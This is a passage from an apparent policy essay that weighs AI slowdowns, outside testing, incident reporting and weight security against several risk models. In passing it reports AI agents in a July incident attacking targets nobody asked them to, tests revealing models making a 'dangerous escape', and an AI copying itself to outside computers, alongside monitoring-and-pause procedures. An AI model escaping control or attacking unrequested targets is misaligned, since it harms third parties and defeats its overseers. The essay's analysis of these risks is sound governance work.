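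| Up to six months, ending when a rival catches up | 242 (67%) | −1.2 | +4.8 |

The third plan does at least as well as the first in every future, so nobody who accepts this model should choose a fixed six months. Choosing between the second and third plans is harder, because the two-month delay loses less if companies waste the time, but the flexible one usually gains more if they don't. The flexible plan also needs someone to notice when a rival catches up, which is difficult if the rival keeps its best model private.

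The result also depends on the harms assumed in the formula. If rivals are as careful as the leaders, being overtaken does no harm, and a fixed six-month delay with a three-month lag does good whenever companies get more than 40 per cent of the benefit. If a month's delay does 0.5 units of harm instead of 0.2, both revised plans do good only if companies get more than half of the benefit. Analysts can measure lags within months, which is a large advantage over the long-run effects of bed nets, but nobody can measure how much worse the world is for each month that a careless rival leads.

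Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to AI policy. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments can't base their plans on a single forecast of progress to 2030. It recommends that governments base controls on what AI can do and keep revising those controls, much like the signposts and triggers of an RDM plan. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a survey in rounds that looks for disagreement instead of consensus, with 29 European experts on AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to RDM and a 2025 study that applied the method to British support for nuclear power. The compute-allocation study in the previous section is closer to the exercise here because it used minimax regret to calculate a choice. Surveys and adaptive frameworks can show which assumptions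 matter, but they don't identify the point at which a policy's overall effect switches between good and bad.

### Mandatory outside testing

Amodei's proposed law, as Parekh summarises it, would make testing compulsory. A public agency or a licensed outside firm would run the tests, and a bad result could stop a company from releasing a model or even training it. Outside evaluators would also work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks.

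Independent testing helps most when it adds to companies' own checks. Suppose 10 of the next 100 models are dangerous and companies would catch 6 of them unaided. If the law required an independent test that catches half of all dangerous models, the test would also catch 2 of the 4 that companies miss, for a total of 8. But if companies stopped checking and relied on the test, the total would fall to 5, one fewer than without the law.

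This false reassurance is a real possibility because the tests are immature. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It describes a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal, and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Passing such a test would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft's safety certificate, and the public might not realise that.

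Critics also worry that the law would protect the companies it is meant to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls its own regulation. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the large companies don't need to capture the rules, because they are proposing them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants AI laws but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

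Some evidence suggests that safety rules would favour large firms. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed during development, and predicts that such costs will make it harder for new companies to compete. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most start-ups but still burden a challenger just as it became a serious competitor.

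In September Sacks had given a different answer. He told Amodei that Anthropic and its peers were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic's voluntary steps show that he was partly right. But the company chose to wait only 14 days itself while favoring a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, presumably because a company that waits alone loses ground to the others. This is a good reason to have a common rule, but not to let the leading companies write it.

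An American testing law also can't stop people from downloading a Chinese model with similar abilities a few months later. For dangers that any capable model would create, such as help with cyberattacks, blocking a release may therefore only delay the danger until then. That delay can still be valuable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before attackers have the same abilities. Testing would help most if defenders could use a model while its public release was on hold.

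### Incident reports and whistleblowers

OpenAI's July disclosure of a breach is the best recent evidence for incident reporting. Altman said that the breach forced the company to pause training, and Amodei cites it as one of his two main reasons for wanting a slowdown. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. One company's report therefore gave its competitors a reason to look for the same problem in their own systems.

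California's law already requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. A national law could cover more incidents and more people. Amodei's plan would require companies to disclose serious incidents, and he welcomes a hotline for reporting them that the White House has agreed on with China. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* also recommends stronger public reporting.

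Protection for whistleblowers matters because a company decides what counts as an incident, and because public warnings are easy to dismiss as politics. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, David Sacks suggested that the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". If an employee can take documents to a regulator in confidence, the regulator can check the claim without having to judge anyone's motives.

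Reporting could backfire by giving attackers a working method or by helping competitors copy a new technique. Regulators can reduce both risks by keeping technical details confidential at first. A more awkward problem is that a company may stop looking for incidents if it expects a penalty for each report. Suppose a company runs 100 demanding tests a year and 5 of them reveal a dangerous escape. If fear of penalties leads it to run only 40, it will probably find 2, and its models will look safer in the official record. A rule that punishes concealment but not honest reports would weaken the incentive to test less.

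The direct cost is probably small, since companies already collect much of the information. Under OpenAI's procedures from August, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. If the staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the run. Sending a report to a regulator after such a pause would add little work.

### Securing models against theft

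A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Better security therefore helps whether the main danger is misuse or misalignment, particularly if it also stops an AI from copying itself to outside computers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes security standards for model weights. Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to restricted computers, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

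Security also makes a slowdown safer, because rivals could shorten their lag by stealing model weights. Suppose the lag is six months and companies get 60 per cent of the possible benefit from a six-month delay. The delay is then worth 0.6 × 6 − 1.2, or +2.4. If a theft cuts the lag to three months, the delay's value falls to 0.6 × 3 − 3 − 1.2, or −2.4.

This benefit is limited, because rivals can also catch up through their own research or distillation. If the best open-weight model is three months behind, a thief gains about three months of general progress by stealing a leading public model. They would gain more by stealing an unreleased one.

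The best reason to doubt that tighter security does good is that it might concentrate power. Perfect security could help one company or government keep a decisive advantage, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition helps prevent such concentration. Leaving models easy to steal is a poor remedy, since the thief might be another government that wants the same advantage. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company would be better, provided that the security rules allow it.

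### How near the measures come to passing

Misalignment and misuse are useful models for judging policies, but three others matter more here than they did for technical work. In the overtaking model, the main danger is that a less careful developer takes the lead. In the power model, the main danger is that a company or government uses AI to dominate everyone else. In the delay model, AI is fairly safe and the main loss is that its benefits arrive late. The table shows how the author judges each policy compared with its baseline.

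| Policy | Misalignment | Misuse | Overtaking | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Good, if companies use the time well | Good | Bad, if longer than the rivals' lag | Unclear | Bad |
| Outside testing | Good, if it adds to companies' own caution | Good, on the same condition | Slightly bad | Good, if evaluators are independent | Slightly bad |
| Incident reporting | Good | Good, if attack details stay confidential | Slightly good, if rivals learn from the reports | Good | About zero |
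| Model security | Good | Good | Good | Unclear | About zero |

A slowdown fails the majority test, with only two of the five models in its favour. Ending the slowdown when a rival catches up removes most of the harm under the overtaking model, but still leaves only two models in favour. Outside testing and model security each pass with three models in favour, and incident reporting passes with four.

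None of the four policies does good on every listed model. Incident reporting comes closest, falling short only by a small administrative cost if AI is safe. The results also depend on which models are included. The suffering and AI welfare models from the previous section don't clearly show whether any of these policies does good or harm. If a donor adds those two models, only incident reporting still does good on a majority, which is now at least four of the seven.

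Supporters can make a good case that reporting is also nearly robust to considerations nobody has listed. It is cheap, a government can change the rules after a bad first year, and the reports may reveal dangers nobody had thought of. The agents in the July incident, for example, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. A short wait that a company can cancel has some of the same advantages, and Anthropic describes its own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

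Opponents can answer that small measures can lead to large changes. A reporting office may become a licensing agency with close ties to the largest firms, and a government that sees few incidents on record may conclude that it is safe to let AI run its armed forces. The rules may also be hard to repeal once companies have built their businesses around them. DiGiovanni objects that preventing one permanent outcome can make another more likely. This applies here too, since a regulator strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project could also help a government control all the others.

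Incident reporting is less vulnerable to this objection than the other three policies because it gives people information without giving anyone the power to stop a project. But people still have to interpret the information, and a frightening report could lead to a race as easily as a slowdown. Therefore, none of the four policies is robust to unlisted considerations in DiGiovanni's sense.
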